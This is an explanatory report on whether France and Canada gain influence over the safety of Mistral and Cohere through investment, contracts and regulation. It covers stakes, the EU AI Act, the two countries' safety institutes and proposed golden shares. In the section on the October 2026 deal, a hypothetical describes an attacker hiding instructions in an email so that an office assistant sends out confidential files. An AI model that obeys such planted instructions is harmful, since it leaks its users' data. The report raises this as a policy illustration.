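# Do governments that back national AI companies such as Mistral and Cohere gain influence over their safety?

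## What is a national AI champion, and what would influence over its safety consist of?

A national champion is a private company that a government chooses to support because it wants a domestic firm in a strategic industry. In artificial intelligence, two prominent examples outside the United States and China are Mistral, which three researchers founded in Paris in 2023, and Cohere, which former Google researchers founded in Toronto in 2019. France and Canada have backed them with public money, contracts and diplomacy. Canada's industry minister, Mélanie Joly, said in 2025 that the government would make Cohere "a Canadian champion", according to BetaKit's *Cohere deal won’t be last time feds take stake in Canadian tech*.

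France and Canada are middle powers, meaning states with economic or diplomatic weight that are neither the United States nor China. They are interested in these companies largely because they want sovereign AI, meaning AI whose models, computers or data a country can keep using under its own law if a foreign supplier or government withdraws. Such a withdrawal happened earlier in 2026, when an export ban temporarily hit the security models of the American company Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

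Sovereignty and safety are separate aims. A model can run on Canadian computers under Canadian law even if nobody outside the company knows whether it helps people write malware. Whether a government that supports a champion also gains influence over its safety depends on what the company needs, what the government wants and how capable the company's models are.

### The two companies and their American rivals

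Mistral sells language models, tools for building AI agents with them, a coding assistant and, increasingly, the computing capacity to run them. In February 2026 it had more than 100 companies as customers, including ASML, TotalEnergies and HSBC, and it had partnerships with the governments of France, Germany, Luxembourg, Greece and Estonia, according to *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year* in The Decoder. About 60 per cent of its revenue came from Europe. Some of its services still ran on American companies' servers.

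Many of Mistral's models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the trained parameters, so the company cannot undo a release. In its September 2026 funding announcement, *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, Mistral presents open weights as a selling point because customers can run and modify the models on their own machines. It has kept some models closed, such as Mistral Medium 3 in 2025.

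Cohere sells only to organisations. It installs its models inside a customer's own systems, which suits banks and other regulated firms. Its main product, North, lets employees set up AI agents for office work. In 2024 and 2025 Cohere published the weights of several of its Command models for research and other non-commercial use, and charged businesses for a licence. Cohere (2026) counted 300 customers in October, including the Royal Bank of Canada, Fujitsu and the German submarine maker TKMS. The Canadian government is also a customer. Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha, a German AI company.

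| | Mistral | Cohere | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation | Over €21bn (September 2026) | C$35.7bn if the full funding round closes (29 October 2026) | US$1.25tn (November 2026) | About US$1.63tn on the stock market (3 December 2026) |
| Revenue | Over US$400m, annualised (February 2026) | US$240m, annual recurring (end of 2025) | US$10bn in the third quarter; about US$50bn annualised (end of September 2026) | US$17bn in the third quarter; US$81bn annualised (31 October 2026) |
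| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 46 or lower for its open-weight models (27 October 2026) | 50 or lower (27 October 2026) | 57, GPT-6 Astra (27 October 2026) | 58, Claude Opus 5.5 (27 October 2026); 65, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

Mistral and Cohere are each worth roughly US$25 billion at recent exchange rates, though some recent press articles still give Mistral's 2025 valuation of €11.7 billion. OpenAI's valuation comes from a private funding round, which Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026) described based on a Bloomberg report. Anthropic's valuation is based on its share price, so it changes daily. CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades* reported that on 3 December the company was on track to add about US$140 billion in one session, which is more than Mistral and Cohere are worth combined.

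The revenue figures are less reliable. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have calculated revenue differently, and Landymore (2026), *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, reports that OpenAI's US$50 billion was US$20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Cohere's last absolute figure comes from an investor memo obtained by CNBC and summarised in BetaKit's *Cohere reportedly soars past revenue target, with $240-million USD ARR*. Since then Cohere has announced only a growth rate, 165 per cent in the year to September 2026. The memo put growth above 50 per cent a quarter during 2025, so recurring revenue was probably US$160 million or less in September 2025 and about US$425 million at most a year later. These uncertainties don't change the order of magnitude. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO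 raises record $81 billion* reports from Anthropic's stock-market filing that its annualised revenue grew by US$10 billion in October 2026 alone. Mistral was aiming for a total of US$1 billion by the end of the year.

The capability index combines tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. When Artificial Analysis (2026) published a new version in October, Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places. A Google model came sixth with 50, so any Mistral or Cohere model on the index scored 50 or less. The best open-weight model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 46. By November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

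These differences in size affect what a middle power's money can buy. Canada has promised Cohere up to C$1.6 billion, nearly a quarter of the round it hopes to complete. The same sum would be about 1 per cent of the US$107 billion that Anthropic raised through its stock-market listing and a private placement in November.

### Four conditions for safety leverage

Safety leverage is a government's ability to make a developer test, disclose, secure, delay or withhold a model when it otherwise would not have. If a company would have run a test anyway, the government's request changed nothing, however warmly both sides describe their cooperation. Four things have to be true for leverage to exist.

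1. The government can withhold something the company needs, such as money, contracts, computing capacity or permission to sell.
2. The threat to withhold it is credible. This depends partly on each side's outside option, meaning what it can fall back on if the negotiation fails.
3. The government would use its bargaining power for safety, and not spend it on jobs or the location of the headquarters.
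4. The company's models matter to the risk in question.

Suppose Cohere has trained a model that is unusually good at finding security holes in software, and the Canadian government wants independent testers to examine it before any customer gets access. Ottawa has money it could withhold, because it is paying its investment in stages that depend on milestones, according to BetaKit's *Feds to buy stake in Cohere via planned $7-billion Series E*.

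It is harder to judge whether Cohere would believe a threat to hold back an instalment. Prime Minister Mark Carney has presented the company as a Canadian success story, so carrying out the threat would embarrass him. It could also lower the value of shares the government already owned. Cohere also has other investors to turn to, including the German retail conglomerate Schwarz Group, which is leading the round, and the chipmaker Nvidia.

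Even if the threat is credible, the government has to want the test more than it wants other things from Cohere. The terms announced so far suggest other priorities. Cohere will report regularly on jobs and investment in Canada, and it has promised to keep its headquarters there. A minister who has to choose between a delayed release and a thousand new jobs may well choose the jobs.

Finally, the test has to reduce the danger. OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Cyber model only to approved security customers; in testing, it had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser. If Cohere's model could do nearly as much, a few weeks of testing might protect many people, but the delay would do little more than protect Cohere's own customers if attackers could already download a better model.

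Informed people could most easily disagree about the fourth condition. Cohere said in 2025 that it was not pursuing "artificial general intelligence" and was concentrating on secure business uses, according to BetaKit's *Cohere secures $500 million USD at $6.8-billion valuation*. That makes it an unlikely source of the most extreme risks. Mistral's case is less simple because its weights are open. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by only about four months on average, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A developer that publishes weights four months behind the frontier permanently releases abilities that only closed models had a few months earlier. The October index suggests a longer lag, with the gap between the best open and closed models growing from 3 points to 12. However, the tests changed at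 the same time, and most now use private data, so the new tests may explain part of the increase.

Either way, Mistral is not the leading open developer. The Chinese company Moonshot's model led in October, and withholding a Mistral model does little to limit misuse while a stronger Chinese one is free to download. Mistral could catch up. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times that new funding would give it about as much computing power as the Chinese laboratories have.

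Some risks depend little on how a company ranks against its competitors. Banks, a submarine maker and several governments use these models for sensitive work, where a model that leaks data or follows an attacker's hidden instructions does harm even if it is mediocre compared with the leading models from San Francisco. A sponsoring government has a strong interest in preventing such failures, and the last two conditions are much easier to meet for these risks.

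### Owner, customer and regulator

A government can deal with an AI company as its owner, its customer or its regulator, and each position gives it different rights.

Company law and the shareholders' agreement set an owner's rights, which include financial information, votes on major decisions and sometimes a board seat. A small holding brings few rights unless the investor negotiates more. Canada has not disclosed the size of its stake in Cohere, according to HeadTopics' *Canada Invests Up to $1.6 Billion in Cohere AI, Gains Ownership Stake*, but C$1.6 billion would buy about 4.5 per cent at the announced valuation. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, has said that the deal gives the government "a seat at the table", which does not necessarily mean a board seat. Under Canadian law, even a director nominated by the government would owe a duty to the company and could not simply follow ministers'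 instructions. A golden share would give a government more power, because it allows a veto over specified decisions regardless of the size of the holding. Governments usually use golden shares to block foreign takeovers, but one could in principle cover the release of a model.

A customer can use a contract to demand security tests before it accepts a product, a right to audit the supplier, fast notice of incidents, or storage of data within the country. These terms cover what the customer buys. A defence ministry can refuse a model that fails its tests, but it cannot stop the company from selling the same model to a bank or publishing the weights unless the contract gives it that right. A customer's influence also depends on its share of the company's revenue and on whether it could switch to another supplier. A government that chose a domestic company to avoid foreign ones has made switching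 harder for itself.

A regulator can order tests, impose fines and take a product off the market, whether or not the government backs the company. Its rules apply to OpenAI as well as Mistral, but it must act within a statute and treat similar companies the same way. Canada writes its own law, but France does not hold regulatory power alone, because the European Commission enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. France can influence those rules when EU governments negotiate them, and it can own part of Mistral through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, but it cannot use the rules to order Mistral to retest a model.

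Diplomatic promotion fits none of these positions. Boursorama (2026) reported that in November 2026 Mensch denied that Mistral was President Emmanuel Macron's personal project, and added that the president's support had been very useful. Such support creates goodwill and gives each side easy access to the other, but it gives the government no right to make demands.

### The rules already in place

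The main binding rules are in the EU's AI Act of 2024. Since August 2025, a provider that places a new general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a large language model) on the European market has had to keep technical documentation, inform the businesses that build on the model, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, but the provider can contest this, and the Commission can also designate models trained with less computing. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under the Act's timetable,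 the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model. Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025, which Mistral, Cohere, OpenAI and Anthropic all signed.

Two other arrangements depend on companies' consent. The first is a set of promises made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 by 16 companies, including these four. They promised to publish frontier safety frameworks, policies that state which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does if it finds them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. No authority can penalise a company that breaks these promises, and some signatories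 have kept them more fully than others. The second arrangement is the AI safety institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced models. Britain set up the first in 2023, and Canada and France have since created their own. Institute staff can find flaws, advise ministers and publish results, but they generally see an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and they cannot block its release.

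### Two hypotheses about sponsorship

One view is that sponsorship gives a government a say in safety. A government that funds a company and uses its products learns more about its plans, and sooner, than an outsider would. It can attach conditions to its money, and managers who hope for another contract have a reason to agree to tests that no law requires. On this view, a middle power with a national champion has influence over at least one developer, when it might otherwise have none.

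The opposing view is that sponsorship gives the state a reason to shield the company. Strict rules might lower the value of the government's shares or slow a firm that ministers have praised in public. Officials who meet regularly with the champion will also hear its objections more often than anyone else's. The likely result is regulatory forbearance, meaning writing weaker rules for a firm, or enforcing existing rules on it less strictly, than the risk alone would justify.

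Both could be true of the same government, which might persuade its champion to accept a private security test while arguing abroad for a lighter law. Evidence for the first view would be a test, disclosure or delay that followed from public support and that the company would otherwise have avoided. Evidence for the second would be a rule that a government weakened, or declined to enforce, for the company's sake. That motive would be hard to establish, because many governments with no AI company to protect have also argued for light regulation, saying that strict rules would drive away investment.

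## What has France given Mistral, and what control has it gained?

France has given Mistral a little capital, a growing amount of government business and a lot of help finding customers. In return, it held about 2 per cent of the company in July 2026, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), from a parliamentary inquiry into France's dependence on foreign technology. France can also block a foreign takeover of Mistral, but it would have that power even if it had never invested. The conditions described in the report concern who owns French technology companies, where their researchers work and where the state keeps its data, and none requires Mistral to test a model before releasing it.

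### Money, contracts and introductions

Bpifrance has owned shares in Mistral since the company's first funding round in 2023, which raised €105 million, a record for a first round in France. Bpifrance's deputy chief executive, Arnaud Caudoux, recalled that the bank already had sovereignty in mind, according to an investigation by the Politico journalist Océane Herrero that the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa republished in September 2026. Bpifrance joined every later round up to the spring of 2026, according to the French technology site Clubic. When Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, Luxembourg became a shareholder and the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund also invested.

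Government contracts came later. France Travail, the national employment agency, signed a partnership with Mistral in early 2025, according to an Armenian translation of Herrero's article on mitk.am. In October 2025, 10,000 civil servants in eight ministries began testing an AI assistant that the government had developed with the company, and by July 2026 the minister for the civil service planned to extend such an assistant to a million civil servants. In November 2025 France and Germany announced a partnership with Mistral and the German software company SAP to bring sovereign AI into their public administrations. In December a framework agreement with the armed forces ministry opened Mistral's models to all the services, the atomic energy commission, the aerospace research office ONERA and the navy's hydrographic service.

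These accounts do not give the value of the contracts, but a figure from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, puts an upper limit on it. In May 2026 he told the inquiry that Mistral did about 70 per cent of its business outside France, according to Contrepoints' *Intelligence artificielle*. French customers therefore bring in around 30 per cent, or roughly US$120 million a year based on February 2026's annualised revenue of just over US$400 million. The French state's share must be smaller, because that total includes private customers such as TotalEnergies.

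President Emmanuel Macron's help is harder to value and may have been worth more. On 11 June 2025 Mistral and Nvidia announced that they would build AI infrastructure in Europe. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on stage that he had told Macron that Mistral needed the support of France's largest companies, and that Macron had asked which ones so that he could call them. By the time of the announcement, BNP Paribas, Orange, Thales and the state railway SNCF had expressed interest.

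Ministers have promoted the company too. In June 2026 Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, said she was very much "like Mistral's sales representative", according to Maddyness (2026). A government demand that Mistral delay a product would have to come from her, or at least not be blocked by her.

Mistral has gained access to the government as well. In 2023 the prime minister's office appointed Mensch to the committee that would draft a French AI strategy. Another member was Cédric O, a former digital minister who had helped launch Mistral and was lobbying for it over the EU's AI Act.

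Mistral needs a lot of computing capacity, which the French state has not supplied. Seven banks, including BNP Paribas and Crédit Agricole, lent it US$830 million for its first data centre, at Bruyères-le-Châtel south of Paris, which was to hold 13,800 Nvidia chips. Mistral is also investing €1.2 billion in Sweden. The state could still influence later sites in France through electricity and permits. Mensch wants to build one gigawatt of capacity by 2029, and he complained to the inquiry that companies willing to pay in advance were taking France's surplus power. The inquiry's rapporteur, the Green MP Cyrielle Chatelain, proposed requiring a state permit for AI data centres. Her list of possible conditions included immunity from non-European law, low water use and access for a variety of models, but not the safety of the models.

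### Who owns Mistral

Mistral has not published a breakdown of its shareholders since the September 2026 round. The latest figures come from different dates, so combining them would not give a current breakdown.

| Shareholder | Last reported share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The three founders | About 35.5% | Before September 2026 |
| French early investors, including Bpifrance | Just over 27% | Before September 2026 |
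| Bpifrance alone | 2% | July 2026 |
| ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines | 11% | September 2025 |
| Andreessen Horowitz, an American fund | About 7% | When it invested |
| Samsung, Advent, funds managed by BlackRock, Luxembourg | Not published | Joined September 2026 |

If Bpifrance bought no shares in September, the shares issued then diluted its holding to about 1.7 per cent, worth around €360 million. Clubic counts the founders with the early French investors and concludes that French shareholders held 62.6 per cent before the round. That figure is a reasonable answer to whether foreigners controlled Mistral, but a poor measure of the government's stake, because private individuals and funds owned almost all of those shares.

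Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign fund, and Sanabil, a Saudi state investor, also bought shares in Mistral in earlier rounds. If Bpifrance asked Mistral to hold back a profitable model over safety concerns, these investors would lose money too, and they might not share those concerns.

### Rights as a shareholder and customer

A 2 per cent holding is too small to block a shareholder vote, and the terms ASML received suggest that Mistral grants extra rights sparingly. ASML invested €1.3 billion and became the largest outside shareholder, but the seat its finance director, Roger Dassen, received on Mistral's strategic committee came without a veto. According to Clubic, no other minority investor had obtained such direct access to strategic discussions, which implies that Bpifrance had not.

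Bpifrance told the inquiry that when it invests in technology companies alongside foreign funds, it generally tries to balance the interests of founders and larger shareholders, and negotiates rights intended to stop the companies from moving their research abroad. Any such rights over Mistral would be in a private shareholders' agreement, so they might go further than the bank described. The closest it came to addressing safety was in its plan to invest €10 billion in AI between 2026 and 2030, which mentions "responsible" foundation models, but the passage the inquiry quoted does not explain what would make a model responsible.

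Chatelain wrote in her summary that the state, as a shareholder, has few means of imposing its choices on cloud services or the location of research. In the full report, she described the past decade as one of support "without conditions". Chatelain sits in opposition and wants a different industrial policy, so she has reason to be severe. Still, French governments have openly pursued goals in both areas for years. If the state rarely achieves even those goals as a shareholder, it is unlikely to secure a safety test that nobody has asked for.

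Mistral wants the government's business. Mensch told the inquiry that the European market was developing too slowly and that public bodies should adopt AI faster, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Pour le patron de Mistral AI, l’Europe doit soutenir ses pépites*. French purchasing rules already contain one security condition. Since 2021, ministries that use a commercial cloud have had to put especially sensitive data on services that meet the standard of ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. This protects government files from hackers and foreign courts, but it applies to every supplier and covers where a model runs rather than what it can do.

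The inquiry also found no coordinated strategy between the state officials who invest in technology companies and those who buy from them. Only the armed forces ministry reported working with the industry ministry to prepare suppliers in advance. Its digital office helps select companies for support and sometimes contributes money. If France has obtained any security testing from Mistral beyond what the law requires, it most likely did so through the defence contract, because the armed forces have the most to lose from a model that leaks information or follows an attacker's instructions. But the public descriptions of that contract are about who may use the models.

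After June 2026, the government could also threaten less credibly to cancel Mistral's contracts. That month, days after Washington cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's models, the prime minister announced that ChapsVision, a French data-analysis company, would replace the American firm Palantir at the domestic intelligence service. After moving away from American suppliers so publicly, the government could hardly replace Mistral with one.

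### Takeover screening and the Apple reports

France's strongest formal power over Mistral comes from its law on foreign investment. An investor from outside the EU needs the economy minister's approval to take control of a French company in a sensitive sector, such as AI research, or to acquire more than 25 per cent of the votes in an unlisted one. The minister can refuse or impose conditions. The industry ministry told the inquiry that it actively used conditions on location, and that its priority was to keep decision-making, research, intellectual property and critical infrastructure in France.

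The limits of France's informal influence became clear in 2025, when press reports claimed that Apple was in talks with Mistral. The reports caused panic at the top of the French state, according to Herrero's investigation. Two advisers told her that the Élysée Palace and the French embassy in Washington had asked Mistral whether the reports were true. The company eventually assured them that there had been no discussions "at the highest level".

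An American company would have needed the minister's approval to buy Mistral, so the minister could have refused or insisted that Mistral's research stay in France. Bpifrance's votes would have made little difference. The founders' third of the shares would have been a much bigger obstacle for Apple, if they wanted to stay independent. The government could also have looked for a friendlier investor. ASML's investment that September pleased Macron, but Herrero does not report that Macron arranged it.

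Officials had to ask Mistral for the facts, even though the public bank Bpifrance was a shareholder. Perhaps Bpifrance knew more and the Élysée only wanted confirmation. But "at the highest level" does not rule out talks at a lower level, and Herrero mentions no independent check. If the French government heard a rumour that Mistral had trained a model with dangerous abilities, it would probably start with a similar phone call. The AI Act requires developers to report models that cross the systemic-risk threshold, but to the European Commission, not the French government.

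Screening would not help in that situation, because it covers only foreign purchases, not the company's other decisions. It is weak even against some foreign influence. Clubic points out that it works better against a sudden takeover than against gradual dilution over ten years of funding rounds. In the inquiry's view, officials also struggle to check whether buyers keep their promises, and the state permanently loses its leverage once a deal has gone through.

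### The proposed golden share

Chatelain's answer was a golden share. In July 2026 she proposed that the state hold one in Mistral and one in ChapsVision. She argued that the two companies had become strategic within months because the state had given them sensitive contracts, while their future lay with investors who cared about returns. Under an ordinance of 2014, such shares would give the state the right to

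- approve or reject an investor who crosses set thresholds of capital or votes;
- oppose the sale or transfer of strategic assets, or a change in how the company uses them, if this could harm France's essential interests;
- receive more information about transactions that affect those assets;
- appoint a representative to the board, without a vote.

At the press conference, she described the veto as covering new shareholders and investment decisions, according to Alliancy's *La commission d'enquête de l'Assemblée nationale réclame un « zéro Microsoft »*. She added that Mistral could keep raising money outside Europe, with the state having the final say.

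The proposal does not mention safety tests or the release of models, but its second right might let the state block a release in an extreme case. Suppose Mistral wanted to publish the weights of a model that could help people attack power stations. The state could argue that publication would change how the company used a strategic asset, and that nobody could reverse it. The company could reply that the power exists to keep assets under French control. European law would also require the state to show that its veto was necessary and proportionate. Chatelain does not make this safety argument, and it is uncertain whether a court would accept it.

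Another of her proposals would reward Mistral for publishing models that it might otherwise keep closed. From 2030 the administration would have to buy open-source software. The rule would also cover AI tools and ban proprietary ones. She wants to save money and to let the state keep running its software whatever happens to the supplier, and both are good reasons for a buyer to want open weights.

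France would have to change the law before it could hold a golden share in Mistral. For companies outside the state's own shareholding agency, the ordinance requires a stock-market listing and a Bpifrance stake of at least 5 per cent on 1 January 2018, five years before Mistral existed. Chatelain wants to drop the listing requirement and the date but keep the 5 per cent threshold. Raising Bpifrance's stake from 2 to 5 per cent would have cost about €350 million at Mistral's 2025 valuation and would cost more than €600 million at its September 2026 valuation.

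A veto might also deter investors. Chatelain expects little damage, because both companies depend largely on public orders for their growth and French diplomacy has raised their profile. It is doubtful that Mistral depends so heavily on public orders, since Mensch says much of its business is outside France, although some of its foreign customers are also governments.

The inquiry adopted its report on 8 July 2026, with 18 recommendations and 29 proposals, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. An inquiry cannot change the law, so the plan that month was to turn its ideas into amendments to bills already before parliament, including one on cybersecurity, and to raise support for start-ups in the budget debate.

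Two further proposals show that Chatelain was concerned with keeping technology companies under European control. Companies that had received subsidies and the research tax credit would have to repay them if they sold themselves to a non-European buyer. Contracts for essential digital services would give the state a free and permanent licence to the software if control passed outside the EU. Neither proposal would restrict what Mistral could release.

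### The evaluation institute

In early 2025 France set up INESIA, a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI, which could examine Mistral's models. It brings together existing public organisations, including ANSSI and the computing research institute Inria. Like other AI safety institutes, it needs companies' consent to see unreleased models.

INESIA can download and test Mistral's open models without needing permission, but only after their release, when attackers can do the same. Bpifrance's shares do not give INESIA earlier access, and neither would the proposed golden share.

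### What limits France's hold

Foreign investors have given Mistral far more money than the French state has. Mensch told the inquiry that venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of the company and that he would gladly have taken European ones, but "there weren't any". If Bpifrance made its next investment conditional on safety tests, Mistral could probably raise the money elsewhere, as Samsung's leading role in the September round suggests. Mistral would find it harder to refuse the same demand from all its large investors, but France would first have to persuade them to make it.

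Mistral's dependence on American suppliers also gives them power over it. Its data centre runs on Nvidia chips, and Microsoft has provided computing power for training its models since 2024. Mensch accepts that Europe needs outside suppliers to compete in AI, but he thinks it can gain bargaining power over them by exporting its own technology. For now, American restrictions on chip exports could harm Mistral more than anything Bpifrance could do with its shares. ASML knows that risk because American pressure forced it to stop delivering machines to China.

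France does not control European support either. In June 2026, the European Commission chose to back EUROPA, an AI consortium that did not include Mistral. This weakens any offer by France to secure European money for Mistral in exchange for concessions. It also gives Mistral a reason to stay on good terms with the Commission.

Macron's departure could change the relationship most. He cannot run again in the presidential election of April 2027, and a dozen officials and technology figures told Herrero that Mistral owed much of its rise to its privileged relationship with him. His successor will inherit the shares and the contracts but need not call chief executives on the company's behalf. If those calls stopped, the state would have less to offer Mistral. But a president who had never praised the company in public could threaten more credibly to withdraw support.

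## What has Canada given Cohere, and what control has it gained?

Canada has promised Cohere up to C$1.84 billion since December 2024, most of it in exchange for shares. In return, Cohere has promised to keep its headquarters in Canada, create at least 1,000 jobs there, spend C$1.7 billion on computing and continue to cooperate with the country's AI safety institute. Only the last promise concerns safety, and it is too vague to measure. The government has kept the commercial terms secret, so it may have obtained more.

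### The first C$240 million

In December 2024 the finance minister, Chrystia Freeland, announced that Canada would invest up to C$240 million in Cohere. This was the first investment from a new C$2 billion programme to expand the country's computing capacity (Department of Finance Canada, *Deputy Prime Minister announces $240 million for Cohere*, 2024). The government finalised the investment in March 2025 as its contribution to a C$725 million project (Government of Canada, 2025).

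The C$240 million was a lot of money for Cohere, so Ottawa was in a good position to set conditions. Cohere's *Consolidated Balance Sheets* list total assets of US$392 million at the end of 2024, of which only US$1.6 million was property and equipment. The sum was then worth about US$170 million, equal to more than two-fifths of those assets.

The conditions Canada has published are about computing. *Advancing state-of-the-art Enterprise Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models with Compute Infrastructure*, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's entry in the federal grants database, describes the money as a "partially conditionally repayable contribution", so Cohere will have to repay part of it in some circumstances. The agreement runs until April 2049. The department expects the money to attract a data-centre company to Canada, with Cohere as its main customer, so that Canadian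 developers have computing capacity at home. The entry lists no expected result for the safety of Cohere's models.

According to its public statement on the *Strategic Response Fund*, the department reviewed the project's effects on climate, nature and the economy, as a cabinet directive requires. Canada can evidently make a routine review part of this kind of funding, but this one did not cover the models Cohere would train.

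The American company CoreWeave built and operates the data centre in Cambridge, Ontario, and Cohere pays to use it. Ottawa therefore could not switch off the machines itself if it wanted Cohere to pause the training of a risky model. It would need either a right to do so in its agreement with Cohere or CoreWeave's help.

Ottawa may soon control some computing more directly. In its November 2026 budget it pledged 500 megawatts of capacity for Canadian companies, and the AI minister, Evan Solomon, told BetaKit that the government could buy capacity and resell it. If it did, it could also stop selling to a company such as Cohere. But Solomon presented the plan as help for small and medium-sized companies that large buyers had crowded out, so Cohere may never depend on it.

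### Cooperation with the safety institute and the civil service

In June 2025 Cohere announced a partnership with the federal government to bring AI into government operations. The partnership included research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on the practical risks of AI and better security safeguards for models, according to BetaKit's *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*. The institute still could not block a model's release.

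The institute is part of a government that also funds Cohere and uses its products. The industry department leads the institute, with help from the National Research Council and the research organisation CIFAR. The same department gave Cohere the C$240 million, and by August 2025 the department's IT unit was testing Cohere's models. Officials who notice a weakness in a model could easily ask the institute to investigate. But publishing a damaging result would embarrass the institute's own department.

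On 19 August 2025 the government signed a memorandum of understanding with Cohere. The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) gives the memorandum's aims as building up the country's AI industry and developing AI services for the government's own use. BetaKit's *Feds sign new agreement with Cohere to explore AI uses* reported that the memorandum was not binding and that Ottawa had not yet awarded Cohere any contracts through it. A government spokesperson told Pique Newsmagazine that the agreement had no "financial component". Cohere declined to give details of the work, and Solomon's office did not answer questions about it.

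The memorandum gave Canada little leverage, since either side could ignore it without penalty. A large contract would have given Ottawa something to withhold.

Public investors were already buying shares in Cohere. Cohere named PSP Investments, which manages the pensions of federal employees, among the backers of its August 2025 funding round. A month later the state-owned Business Development Bank of Canada and the investment firm Nexxus committed US$100 million between them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia-Backed Cohere Valued at $7 Billion as Capital Flows In* (2025). These holdings gave ministers little direct influence, because the bank and the pension fund invest at arm's length from the government and the fund has to put its pensioners first.

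### The October 2026 deal

On 29 October 2026, a year after the industry minister pledged to make Cohere a champion, Prime Minister Mark Carney announced that Canada would buy up to C$1.6 billion of the company's shares. The buyer is the Canada Development Investment Corporation, a state-owned company that manages assets for the government. That is about €1 billion, nearly three times the value of Bpifrance's stake in Mistral. According to BetaKit, it is probably the largest single investment a Canadian government has made in a technology company's shares.

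The government's press release, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), lists five commitments.

| What Cohere promised | Main purpose | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Create at least 1,000 new technical jobs in Canada | Economic | 2030 |
| Commit at least C$1.7 billion to additional computing infrastructure in Canada | Economic and sovereignty | 2030 |
| Stay incorporated and headquartered in Canada | Sovereignty | None published |
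| Invest in Canadian research partnerships and create opportunities for students and graduates | Economic | None published |
| Keep working with the Canadian AI Safety Institute | Safety | None published |

Solomon would not disclose the milestones for the staged payments, but he told BetaKit that "jobs and revenue targets are key".

Some press reports, including one on HeadTopics, say Cohere promised to invest C$4 billion rather than C$1.7 billion. The larger figure is Cohere's own estimate, from a 5 November statement that it expected to spend more than C$4 billion on research and infrastructure in Canada between 2024 and 2031. That total covers research as well as computing, and it includes spending from before the deal. Cohere's figure of 1,500 new jobs by 2031 also differs from the government's because only about 1,000 of them are technical. The figures in the government's list are a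 better guide to what Ottawa can hold the company to.

Even the promised C$1.7 billion may not change Cohere's behaviour much. The sum is only slightly more than the government is putting in, and Cohere needs computing power to build its models anyway, so the promise mainly affects where Cohere buys it.

### What the safety promise requires

Cohere agreed to "keep working" with the institute "to champion the safe development and use of advanced AI". It could arguably meet this commitment by holding a joint workshop once a year, since the published wording does not mention testing before release, access to unreleased models, publication of results or what would happen if the institute found a serious flaw.

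The promise also continues cooperation that was already under way, so it gives Canada more leverage over safety only if Cohere might otherwise have stopped cooperating. In that case it could have some value, because to stop now, Cohere would have to break a public promise to the prime minister.

The government had already been more specific in June 2026, when the Prime Minister's Office promised in *Prime Minister Carney launches AI for All* (2026) to expand the institute's ability to "conduct transparent evaluations of AI models". Less than five months later, the government was negotiating with a developer that wanted C$1.6 billion from it, a good opportunity to arrange such an evaluation.

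Cohere may have agreed to one in private, but more likely the government did not ask, or asked and settled for less. Carney would have had good reason to announce an agreement, since he was telling Canadians that the country was building AI "in the right way", as Global News reported. The institute might also have preferred informal cooperation, because companies may share more with researchers who cannot punish them.

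The revenue targets could even work against safety. Suppose Cohere plans to release a new version of its office assistant in December. In November, the institute finds that an attacker can hide instructions in an email and make the assistant send out confidential files. Fixing the problem would take three months. The delay would cost Cohere sales, and if it missed a revenue target as a result, it could also lose an instalment of public money. Ottawa could relax the target, but Cohere's managers could not count on that when deciding whether to delay.

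### How large the stake is and what it allows

Canada would own an estimated 4.5 per cent of Cohere if it pays the full C$1.6 billion and Cohere raises all C$7 billion of its planned round. Cohere based its valuation of C$35.7 billion on that round.

The estimate also assumes that Canada pays the same price per share in every instalment. If shares cost more in later instalments because Cohere had become more valuable, Canada would end up with less than 4.5 per cent. If Canada paid only half the money, its stake would be about 2.2 per cent. If Cohere raised only C$5 billion at the same price per share, Canada's full investment would buy a larger stake of about 4.7 per cent.

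The Business Development Bank's earlier investment could add about 1 percentage point at most. It was part of a joint US$100 million commitment made when Cohere was worth about US$7 billion, and the new shares dilute it.

A stake of this size gives Canada few rights by default. Under federal and Ontario company law, shareholders need 5 per cent of the votes to demand a meeting, and more than a third of the votes cast to block a fundamental change such as a merger. The two state-owned investors might together have enough votes to demand a meeting. But shareholders could not normally use it to order Cohere to delay a model, because the directors run the company.

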